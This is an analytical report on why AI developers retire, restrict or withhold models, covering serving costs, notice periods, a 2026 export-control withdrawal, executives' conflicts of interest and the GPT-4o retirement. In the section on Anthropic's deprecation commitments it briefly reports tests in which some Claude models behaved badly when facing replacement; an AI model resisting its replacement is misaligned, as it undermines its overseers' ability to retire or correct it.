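| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | $33.0 million | $33 | $48 million |
| 100,000 | 20 | $7.8 million | $78 | $4.8 million |
| 10,000 | 4 | $5.6 million | $556 | $0.5 million |

The company loses money by retiring the model if a million people use it, but gains money if 100,000 do, roughly the number that Fortune (2026) estimated were still using GPT-4o every day. With 10,000 users, the company would gain even if all of them cancelled, because their subscriptions bring in only $2.4 million.

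The table overstates the savings, since users who stay will move to another model that also needs hardware to serve them. If that model costs as much per token, the 80,000 who stay in the middle row still need 16 machines, and the saving falls to about $5.6 million. That is only slightly more than the revenue at risk, so a small error in the forecast of cancellations could reverse the decision. When hardware is scarce, however, the rental price understates the cost of keeping the old model. If each machine could earn $500,000 a year running a newer model, keeping the old one for 100,000 users would cost $15 million.

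Companies can reduce these costs by letting several old models share machines. Xiang and colleagues built a system that switches a GPU between models in the middle of answering requests. Alibaba used it for tens of models and needed 213 GPUs instead of 1,192. Those models had at most 72 billion weights, though, and much larger ones are harder to combine. *ModelLess* (2026) explains that a large model spread across several GPUs fills their memory and leaves no room for a second one, so its system switches the whole group from one model to another.

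Rarely used models could share machines, since many sit idle most of the time. *C2CServe* (2026) examined three weeks of traffic to 89 models at Alibaba and found that the median active model was idle in 96% of the hours observed. The main drawback of sharing is the delay while a requested model loads. *Talaria* (2026) describes a prototype that takes turns running rarely used models with hundreds of billions of weights, while popular models keep their own machines. Many people attached to an old model would presumably accept a short wait. A company that cites cost as its reason for retiring a model should therefore be able to explain why slower access would not have been enough.

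### OpenAI's notice periods

OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before it removes a generally available model from the API, and at least three months' notice for specialised versions. It may retire previews, which it releases for early testing, with as little as two weeks' notice. It can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons.

On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice instead of its own minimum of six. Its list of retirements includes no safety or compliance reason for the shorter period. OpenAI gave the full six months' notice for other models on the list, including GPT-5 and o3.

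People who use ChatGPT have less protection. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from the app without warning, then restored GPT-4o within days. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes Altman as saying that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on in their work "was a mistake". The newsletter proposed at least several months' notice unless a model might cause catastrophic harm. Its writer discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.

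OpenAI continued to retire models from the app quickly. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that GPT-5.1 was removed from ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after its release, although developers can use it until April 2027. Business and education customers kept GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT for seven weeks after other users lost it. They may have needed the extra time because they had built the model into their work. They are also valuable customers, so the extension is consistent with a commercial motive too.

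OpenAI seldom cites cost. In a 2025 announcement to developers, its *Deprecations* page refers to reliability, an easier choice of models and declining use. An email that a user posted on OpenAI's forum as *Deprecation notice* gives similar reasons for the 2026 retirements. These reasons are compatible with saving money, since a model costs more per user as its use declines.

### Anthropic's retirements and preserved weights

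Anthropic is more explicit about hardware, saying on its *Model deprecations* page that it retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases". It promises at least 60 days' notice, a third of OpenAI's usual minimum, and every notice it gave in 2026 was between 60 and 62 days. But it also publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release, so developers have some warning before the formal notice.

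Anthropic removed Claude Opus 4.1 from its API exactly a year after releasing it, while OpenAI will have offered one version of GPT-4o to developers for about 29 months. This shows that a leading developer can support models for longer, though not that Anthropic had spare hardware. Some Claude models may stay available longer elsewhere, because Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the ones they run on their cloud services.

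Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) acknowledges that retiring models has downsides beyond inconvenience, including for users attached to particular models and researchers who need old models for comparison. It also describes tests in which some Claude models behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Its most speculative concern is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

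Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences, but it did not commit to acting on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for a standard interview procedure and more help for users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a procedure and published a page of advice for those users.

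Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers and to developers who apply, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It also gave the model a newsletter for its essays, after the model expressed an interest in sharing its reflections. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users and researchers were fond of it, and did not promise to do the same for other models. It has since retired seven more models from its API.

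Anthropic says it can't keep every model publicly available because the cost and complexity of doing so rise roughly in line with the number of models it serves. That is plausible if each model needs its own machines and upkeep, but Anthropic has not published what it cost to keep any retired model available.

### Google's schedules and public weights

Google has usually set a retirement date about a year after releasing a stable version of Gemini. It released one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024 and shut it down in September 2025. Previews can change much faster. In May 2025 Google redirected requests for a March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer version, so developers using the old name received the newer model.

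Retirement dates matter much less for models with public weights, such as Meta's early Llama models, because users can keep running their copies if they pay for the hardware. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes an academic service on which each of the largest permanently loaded models occupies a machine with eight GPUs. At the $2 rate used above, each machine costs about $140,000 a year, too much for most individuals but manageable for a group of institutions. The service loads less popular models only on request.

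### The forced withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The most abrupt model withdrawal of 2026 began on 12 June, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to two new models, Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the department relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, saying it had to do so to be sure of complying.

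In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details. The company understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic said that no developer could yet prevent every jailbreak, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

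In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said that Anthropic had been unwilling to address the problem and had damaged the government's trust. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests instead that the administration was continuing its feud with Anthropic over military use. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right, because outsiders have seen little of what the government saw.

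The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models, and tell the government about malicious activity. These terms did not require Anthropic to give up either model.

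The profit claim cannot explain the withdrawal, because Anthropic lost sales during it. Profit may still have influenced the original release, since Anthropic went ahead despite expecting someone to defeat the safeguards eventually. However, Anthropic had also kept customers' data for 30 days to help detect attacks, and it said this policy lost it business. In September, Anthropic released updated models meant to address complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The update alone does not show that Anthropic traded safety for sales, because better-targeted safeguards can block fewer legitimate requests without becoming weaker.

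### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

Less than two weeks after the order to Anthropic, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI gave access to about 20 companies. Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026).

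OpenAI said it would have preferred a different kind of release. Altman reportedly told staff that cooperating was the best way to make the model widely available soon, so complying also served the company's commercial interest. OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested it.

Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a White House official insisted that companies need no permission and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". That accurately describes the president's executive order of 2 June, which rules out compulsory licensing. Just Security adds that the president could not have imposed a licensing system without authority from Congress.

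But OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its best models overnight, and a request from the same government would have been hard to refuse. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly completed its framework for reviewing models in August but did not publish it, so the public cannot check what companies agree to or whether the framework treats them equally.

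### Models that stay inside the company

Companies also train models that they never release to the public. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that employees used it heavily for coding and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to sell.

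A company can also release a model but restrict access to some of its abilities. OpenAI initially gave only trusted testers access to Astra's strongest cyberattack abilities, and OpenAI's *Changelog* describes two levels of access reserved for approved security specialists. These limits reduce the risk of misuse without withdrawing the whole model, but they also let the company decide who may use its most powerful tools.

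Mills (2026), citing more than two dozen sources, reported in *Scoop* that by November many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

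A company that keeps a model internal gives up revenue from selling it but can still use it to write software, speed up research and build the next product. Withholding a model can therefore be profitable, particularly if rivals have nothing as good, and it could also widen the gap between the company and everyone else. The decision would count as a sacrifice for safety only if it also limited the company's own use of the model.

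### Who must approve each kind of decision

| Main reason | Example | Who decides or must approve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | Anthropic retires older Claude models to free hardware | Management |
| Safety | OpenAI limits access to Astra's cyberattack abilities | Management first; OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can demand more |
| Law | Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department gives the order; the company can challenge it in court |
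| Competition | A developer keeps its weights secret | Management; at Meta, in effect Zuckerberg |
| Strategy | OpenAI offers fewer models in ChatGPT | Management |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says that anyone outside management must approve an ordinary model retirement, though their boards could reverse one. Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights is company policy, and the company has not said that the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to agree to a change. New releases get more scrutiny than retirements, and in some cases the trust must approve Anthropic's risk report.

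Most decisions combine several reasons, and management chooses which to announce. The company's later actions can help narrow them down. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown. If OpenAI sells such access, it evidently doesn't consider the model too dangerous for those customers, and it probably shut the model down mainly to cut costs or simplify its product range. We can't infer the same about a model's removal from ChatGPT, where it might harm vulnerable people whom a business customer's software would never reach.

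## What evidence would prove or refute the charge

To prove that an executive chose a product or supplier for personal gain, an accuser has to show that the executive had an interest in the outcome that other shareholders did not share, knew about it at the time, and influenced the decision. The accuser also has to show that the company would have decided differently without that interest.

Critics often establish only the financial interest, because court exhibits and company filings make it the easiest element to prove. There is seldom doubt that an executive knew about a large stake, though they may not know what an investment fund holds. The interest can influence a decision indirectly, since staff who know what their chief executive owns may favour it without being told to. The hardest element to prove is that the decision would have been different without the interest. An executive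 who owns a third of a supplier may recommend it because it is the best one available. In that case the stake did not cause the choice, though the company should still manage the conflict.

Proving the profit claim requires only evidence that managers or directors knew roughly what users or the public would lose and still gave profit too much weight, whether or not they had a private interest in the decision.

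### How much a piece of evidence should count

Evidence supports a charge only if it is more likely to turn up when the charge is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures the difference:

Likelihood ratio = chance of the evidence if the charge is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false

Multiplying the prior odds that the charge is true by this ratio gives the odds after considering the evidence. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 favours the accused.

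Suppose a chief executive owns a quarter of a chip maker. Her AI company retires an old model that runs on another firm's chips and moves its users to a newer one that runs on the chip maker's. The charge is that she pushed for the retirement to increase the chip maker's sales. Someone who knows only this thinks the charge has a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. The table shows how each finding, taken alone, would change that estimate. All the figures are invented.

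| Finding | Chance if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The chip maker's sales rise | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% |
| The retirement comes a month before the chip maker seeks new investors | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 27% |
| In a message, she tells staff not to show the board a cheap way of keeping the old model | 20% | 1% | 20 | 83% |
| A full search finds no such message | 80% | 99% | 0.81 | 17% |

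Sales would rise whatever her reasons were, so the profitable result is almost no evidence of what they were. The date is only slightly better evidence, because companies make many announcements and start-ups often look for money. If the two findings are independent, together they raise the probability from 20% to just 28%. Nobody would have suspected her without the stake, so the initial 20% already accounts for her motive, which should not count again.

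The message is strong evidence for the charge because an innocent executive would hardly ever write it. Not finding one does little to clear an executive, since most guilty executives wouldn't write it either. A reader who thought the charge was 5% likely to be true would raise that to only 51% after seeing the message, so people who agree about the strength of the evidence can still disagree about the charge if they started with different estimates.

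Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely for a real company. Estimating them is still useful because the accuser has to consider how often an innocent company would produce the same facts. It also guards against counting one source several times. For example, the House Oversight Committee's letter and many news articles took their accounts of Altman's Helion proposal from the Wall Street Journal, so they add almost nothing to the likelihood ratio of the Journal's original report.

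### The strongest and weakest kinds of evidence

| Evidence, strongest first | Would support the charge | Would clear the accused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages and board minutes | The executive links the choice to the stake or hides an alternative | Records from before the decision give a sound reason, and the people who supplied it had no stake |
| Recusal records | The executive proposed or negotiated the deal before stepping aside | The executive declared the stake and stayed out from the start, while others compared alternatives |
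| Pay terms | A bonus depends on a figure that the decision would change | The decision could not affect the payout |
| Cost and usage data | The choice hurt the company but helped the executive's other business | The choice made sense for the company on ordinary assumptions |
| Comparison with other companies | Only companies whose leaders have such a stake make this choice | Companies whose leaders have no such stake do the same in similar conditions |
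| Testimony of former staff | Someone present describes the executive favouring the stake | Several people present describe an open decision made for other reasons |

Messages are usually better evidence than meeting minutes, which company lawyers often edit with a future lawsuit in mind. A document that explains a decision a week before it happens is much better evidence than one written after users complain. Even private writing can be ambiguous, as the argument over Brockman's journal showed.

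A recusal record is useful only if it covers the whole decision, including who first suggested the deal, who chose the alternatives it was compared with, and when the conflicted person withdrew.

Pay terms matter when they give an executive an incentive that other shareholders don't have. For example, a bonus for reaching a profit margin by December could encourage an executive to retire an expensive model in November, even if the company would do better by waiting until March. Ordinary shares don't create that incentive, because their value also depends on what happens after December.

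Cost and usage data can clear a founder of acting from private interest while strengthening the case against the company. If an old model loses $40 million a year and few people use it, any profit-seeking manager would retire it, so the founder's private interest is not needed to explain the decision. The same figures support the claim that the company put profit first if those few users had no good substitute and the company knew it.

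Comparisons between companies are weaker evidence because only a handful develop frontier models, and they differ in many ways besides their leaders' investments. Comparisons can still help explain routine practices. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all retire models within a few years, although their leaders hold very different stakes, so personal gain is a poor explanation for retirement in general. It could still have influenced a particular decision.

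Former staff may resent the company, or may own shares and want it to prosper. Many did not witness the decisive conversation. Sworn testimony from someone who did can still be strong evidence, and an investigator can use even weak testimony to decide which documents to request.

### Share sales and deals with insiders

The SEC rule in eCFR's *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons* requires a company that sells shares to the public in the United States to describe its deals worth more than $120,000 in which insiders have a material interest. Insiders include directors, executives, holders of more than 5% of the company's voting shares, and their close relatives. The company must name the insider and give the approximate value of the deal and of the insider's interest. It must also describe its policy for approving such deals and identify any that bypassed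 it.

For a company's first share sale, the rule covers the last three financial years and the current year so far. If OpenAI published its filing in the first half of 2027, the disclosures would probably go back to January 2024, early enough to include the Helion power agreement. If it waited until 2028, a deal that began and ended in 2024 would not be covered.

The rule also has exceptions relevant to these allegations. A stake in a supplier generally doesn't count if the company's insiders together own less than 10% of that supplier. Altman's holding in Helion is far above that level, but OpenAI would probably not have to list its computing deal with Cerebras, because his stake there is small. OpenAI also wouldn't have to report the Helion investment it rejected, because the rule covers only deals that have happened or are still under consideration. Benefits that all holders of a class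 of shares receive equally are also exempt, which roughly matches the distinction between company profit and personal gain.

A filing would be much more reliable evidence of interests and approval policies than of motives. The disclosure rule doesn't require a comparison with market prices, such as the one Alphabet gave for its founders' hangar.

Companies sometimes break the rule. Mondaq's *SEC enforcement reminds companies to disclose related person transactions with family members* describes a January 2025 settlement in which a software and payments company paid a penalty for failing to disclose $4.7 million in payments over three years to the siblings and children of its executives and directors. The rule also covers executives' spouses, so if Anthropic pays Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, more than $120,000 a year, it must report the payments.

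### Executive pay

Listed companies must also disclose what they pay their chief executive, their finance chief and usually their three other best-paid executives. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* that Daniela Amodei's total for 2025 was $16.4 million. Most of Dario Amodei's package was stock and options. The board also promised both of them more shares in 2026, some conditional on their staying at the company and others on the listing. The listing award gave them a personal reason to take Anthropic public, but no obvious reason to retire one model and keep another.

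In November 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed limiting these pay disclosures to the chief executive and chief financial officer in most cases. Companies would no longer have to publish the pay of a president such as Daniela Amodei or, if OpenAI lists, Brockman. The proposal would also raise the reporting threshold for executives' perks from $10,000 to $150,000. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) explains that the present rules still apply and that, if the SEC adopted the change in 2027, most companies would first have to use the new rules in 2029.

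An earlier proposal could affect OpenAI sooner. Mondaq's *SEC proposes filer status changes with significant executive compensation disclosure implications* reports that newly listed companies of any size would qualify for reduced pay disclosure for at least five years. SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda has also suggested raising the threshold for reporting deals with insiders, according to Haynes Boone's *SEC Commissioner Mark T. Uyeda Signals Possible Shifts in Executive Compensation Disclosure*. At companies run by several founders, cutting the list of well-paid executives would remove a way to check the founders' incentives, though it may spare investors some unnecessary detail.

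### A nonprofit's tax return

Most American charities must file an annual return, Form 990, and give a copy to anyone who asks. The return lists directors' pay from the charity and organisations it controls, as well as certain loans to insiders and business deals with them. The OpenAI Foundation's return shows what the Foundation owns and gives away. It would not normally list a contract between OpenAI's commercial company and one of Altman's investments, because the Foundation is not a party to it.

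Federal tax law also penalises insiders who receive more from a public charity than they give in return. If such a charity pays a director $10 million for a building worth $6 million, the excess benefit is $4 million. The director must repay that amount with interest and owes a 25% tax on it, or $1 million. A director who fails to repay in time owes a further 200%, or $8 million. Managers who knowingly approved the deal can owe a smaller tax.

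A charity can protect itself by having people without a conflict of interest approve the deal in advance, using prices from comparable transactions, and record their reasons at the time. The US Internal Revenue Service then presumes that the price was fair unless it finds good evidence otherwise. Much the same records would help clear an executive of the wider charge.

It isn't clear how far the law applies to OpenAI's dealings. It covers benefits that a charity provides through a company it controls, but it defines control as holding more than half of the stock by votes or value. The Foundation owns less than a quarter of OpenAI's equity but appoints every director, so lawyers could argue either way. The law also treats a supplier as an insider if insiders together hold more than 35% of the supplier's votes. Altman's roughly one-third stake in Helion is close to that threshold, and Brockman's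 shares might count towards it. Even if the IRS investigated, it would have to keep its findings confidential unless the matter went to court.

### Shareholders' access to records

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets a shareholder with even one share ask to inspect company records for a proper purpose. Suing over the balancing duty requires a much larger holding, 2% or $2 million. A shareholder who wants records because they suspect wrongdoing must show the court some credible basis for the suspicion, which takes more than curiosity and probably more than a coincidence of dates.

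Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Shareholders can generally obtain board minutes, papers given to the board and the questionnaires that directors complete about their independence. Courts will seldom order a company to hand over emails unless the formal records are missing or the shareholder makes an unusually strong case. Someone who owns a single Anthropic share could ask for board papers about a suspect contract. If management retired a model without consulting the board, there may be no such papers.

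At OpenAI, only shareholders, including employees and investors who hold stock, could try to inspect the company's records. Start-ups often ask employees to waive their inspection rights when they receive stock, so some shareholders may have no access. Texas law, which governs SpaceX, excludes most emails and text messages from the records shareholders can inspect.

Delaware's self-dealing law can make a lawsuit easier to win than the moral charge is to prove. The law protects a deal if directors with no stake in it learn the important facts and approve it in good faith. Otherwise, the insider may have to prove that both the bargaining and the price were fair. The shareholder need not prove that the company would have chosen another supplier without the conflict, so the insider can lose over a bad process even if nobody can tell whether it changed the outcome.

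### Prosecutors, Congress and the courts

The attorneys general of Delaware and California have broad powers to demand records from charities and question the people who run them. They could compare OpenAI's recusal records with messages from the same week, which hardly anyone outside the company can do. But they often investigate in private, and the public may learn nothing unless an investigation leads to a lawsuit or a published settlement.

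Congress can issue subpoenas, which are enforceable orders to provide documents or testimony, but the House Oversight Committee's letter to OpenAI was only a request.

Lawsuits produce the fullest evidence. Once a judge allows a claim to proceed, each side can demand relevant messages and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. Musk's lawsuit made Brockman's journal public this way. But judges can seal trade secrets, so even in a case about a model's retirement, what it costs to run the model might stay hidden.

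Users have fewer routes to discovery. The terms most American customers accept for ChatGPT require private arbitration of disputes and restrict class actions. Arbitrators usually allow less discovery than courts. Those terms do not bind a state attorney general who sues under consumer law. Such a case could reveal when OpenAI decided to retire a model and what its managers believed when they reassured customers.

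### Protection for whistleblowers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects frontier developers' employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

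The act has little to do with self-dealing. It defines a catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who saw a founder steer a contract would need other protection. California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report a suspected breach of state or federal law to the government or to a manager. People who report securities violations to the SEC can receive 10% to 30% of the money it collects if the penalties exceed $1 million, including when an unlisted company misled its investors. These laws offer much less protection to someone who takes documents to a newspaper.

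Contracts can keep former staff quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it threaten the vested equity of departing employees who refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms. While the terms were in force, former staff's silence was weak evidence of good conduct, because people who had seen misconduct had a strong reason to say nothing.

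### What outsiders can check now

Readers can search Anthropic's public prospectus for founders' pay, deals with insiders and the rules for approving them. Its 33 exhibits include contracts with suppliers. Rijo found, for example, that $42 billion of notes connected with Broadcom's chips carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. The letters containing the SEC's questions about the prospectus and Anthropic's answers should also become public. Squire Patton Boggs' *Securities and Exchange Commission Expands Nonpublic Review Process for Draft Registration Statements* says the SEC releases such letters no earlier than 20 business days after a registration takes effect. Anthropic's took effect on 18 November 2026, so the letters could appear from mid-December.

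OpenAI's filing remains confidential. O'Brien's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that when the company announced the filing in June, it said "it may be a while" before a listing because some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. The listing is now expected in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Under the procedure in the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*, a company must publish its filing and the earlier confidential drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. Readers could then compare the drafts to see whether OpenAI had added to or changed its disclosures about Altman's investments.

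For now, a journalist can combine the Foundation's tax return, the California agreement and the exhibits from Musk's lawsuit. Users can save a company's promises about a model and compare them with archived copies of its retirement page. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, publishes how much text each one handles. These figures can show whether OpenRouter's customers are using an old model less, but exclude the companies' apps and most direct API traffic.

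Outsiders can't see what an OpenAI model costs to serve, how many users would leave if OpenAI retired it or who first proposed retiring it. They also can't see OpenAI's recusal rules or the price comparisons behind its contracts with Altman's companies. Refusing to answer questions about these is weak evidence of guilt, because companies with nothing to hide also keep costs and contracts secret. A company could instead let an independent auditor examine its records and publish a short finding on who took part in a decision, which alternatives they considered and whether the stated reason matched the figures, without revealing trade secrets.

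## The retirement of GPT-4o as a test case

GPT-4o has a fuller public record than any other retired model. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT twice, and Altman made public promises about it in between. Researchers have studied the people who wanted it back, and families have sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT.

### Two removals from ChatGPT

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any model except the original (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from the app. It gave no notice period (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*), and old conversations reopened in GPT-5. Developers kept access through the API.

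The next day, Altman said on Reddit that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for subscribers and "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August all paying users had it again, but free users did not. "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice," Altman wrote. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, also promised a warning, "just like we do in the API", in an interview reproduced in techyes' *Chatgpt 4o gpt 5 model backlash replacement*.

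In September, OpenAI began switching some sensitive or emotional conversations to other models, regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI called this a safety measure, but *Keep4o*, a users' website, says the routing actually reduced costs. That is doubtful, because OpenAI had said it would send such conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and usually cost more per answer.

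Altman said in late October, "We have no plans to sunset 4o," according to a case file from #Keep4o Community campaigners (2026). On 18 November OpenAI told developers that it would remove chatgpt-4o-latest, the API version matching the one in ChatGPT, on 17 February 2026. A spokesperson stressed that the date applied only to the API, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model*.

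On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users* set the announcement beside Altman's promise of plenty of notice. OpenAI had given developers 91 days' notice for chatgpt-4o-latest. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5. ChatGPT users got less notice for GPT-4o than OpenAI gave in any of these other cases, so by these standards it broke Altman's promise.

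Older versions of GPT-4o will stay in the API until 14 January 2027, but the newest of them dates from November 2024. Wu notes that OpenAI never released a fixed copy of the later version that ChatGPT users knew in 2025. Since 17 February 2026, people who turn to the API have therefore only been able to use versions slightly different from the one they lost.

### What the 0.1% figure measures

OpenAI's two main stated reasons for the retirement were that its newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that users had missed, and that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day. The company also said that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people use. The announcement did not mention the cost of running the model or the lawsuits.

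OpenAI did not say how many users it was counting. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) assumed 100 million daily users, which gives 100,000 people. If OpenAI meant a share of its weekly users, who already numbered 700 million in August 2025, the figure would be at least 700,000.

The percentage also appears to include people on the free plan, who could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. A daily count leaves out anyone who used the model only once or twice a week.

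Use of GPT-4o had fallen partly because OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default, restricted GPT-4o to subscribers and routed some of their conversations to other models. The low figure shows that few people still used GPT-4o, but not that those who had stopped using it preferred its replacements.

### Research on the users

The main peer-reviewed study, Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), covers the first removal. It examined 1,482 English-language posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and some did both. Posts that complained of losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to mention users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%). This suggests that people objected to how OpenAI removed the model as well as to losing it. However, the posts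 came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their feelings when writing for an audience.

Wu's preprint covers a longer period, with 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts up to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Wu used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts. The average account posted about ten times, so the most active campaigners strongly influenced these percentages.

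The paper *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that the protest was a grief reaction, not a rational judgment that the new models were less capable. Grief was clearly a large part of it, but the Japanese and English comments collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) include complaints about GPT-5's reasoning as well as mourning for a lost companion. The people in Lai's study who had built their work around GPT-4o also had a practical loss.

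The campaigners' *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025) deals most directly with disability. Its February 2026 version reports 645 respondents after excluding people who failed basic checks, although the campaigners' press release gave 604. Among users with a disability or health condition, 65% called GPT-4o a significant or essential aid. Most had looked for a substitute, and 95% of those who had tried said no other AI model was adequate.

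Duchesne and Xu recruited survey participants through the #keep4o hashtag and a forum for complaints about ChatGPT. They acknowledge that the results do not represent ordinary users and that they both belong to the movement. Their comparison of GPT-4o's benefits with those of antidepressants is unsound because drug trials assign patients at random to a drug or a placebo, whereas this survey asked enthusiasts to remember how they felt before using the model.

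The campaigners' case file relies on the same survey and the same 61,846 posts, so it adds little independent evidence. Together, the studies show that some people lost something they valued highly and could not easily replace, but they do not show how many.

### Serving cost

OpenAI has not published what GPT-4o cost to run, but the earlier cost formula gives a rough estimate. Suppose 800,000 people each send 20 messages a day and get a 500-token answer to each. GPT-4o then writes 8 billion tokens a day, an average of about 93,000 a second. If demand at the busiest hour is twice the average, OpenAI needs capacity for about 185,000 tokens a second.

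A machine with eight GPUs costs $140,000 a year, as before. This estimate assumes the machine produces 2,000 tokens a second, a fifth of the earlier figure, to allow for a larger model and long conversations. OpenAI would need 93 machines, costing $13 million a year. Another $5 million for upkeep brings the total to $18 million.

If a fifth of these users cancelled their $20 monthly subscriptions, OpenAI would lose $38.4 million a year. If the replacement model cost as much to run as GPT-4o, serving the remaining users would still take 75 machines, so retiring GPT-4o would save only $7.5 million. The table changes these assumptions one row at a time.

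| Assumptions | Yearly cost of GPT-4o | Saved by retiring it | Revenue at risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | $18.0 million | $7.5 million | $38.4 million |
| 100,000 users | $6.7 million | $5.3 million | $4.8 million |
| Only 2% of users cancel | $18.0 million | $5.3 million | $3.8 million |
| Each machine could earn $500,000 a year on other work | $51.5 million | $14.0 million | $38.4 million |
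| 100 messages a day, and the new model needs a third of the hardware | $69.8 million | $52.5 million | $38.4 million |

OpenAI gains financially from the retirement in the second, third and last rows. The result depends most on how many people cancel. With 800,000 users, OpenAI gains only if fewer than about 3% cancel, but with 100,000 users the threshold rises to about 22%. OpenAI may well have expected few cancellations, since most subscribers also use ChatGPT for other things.

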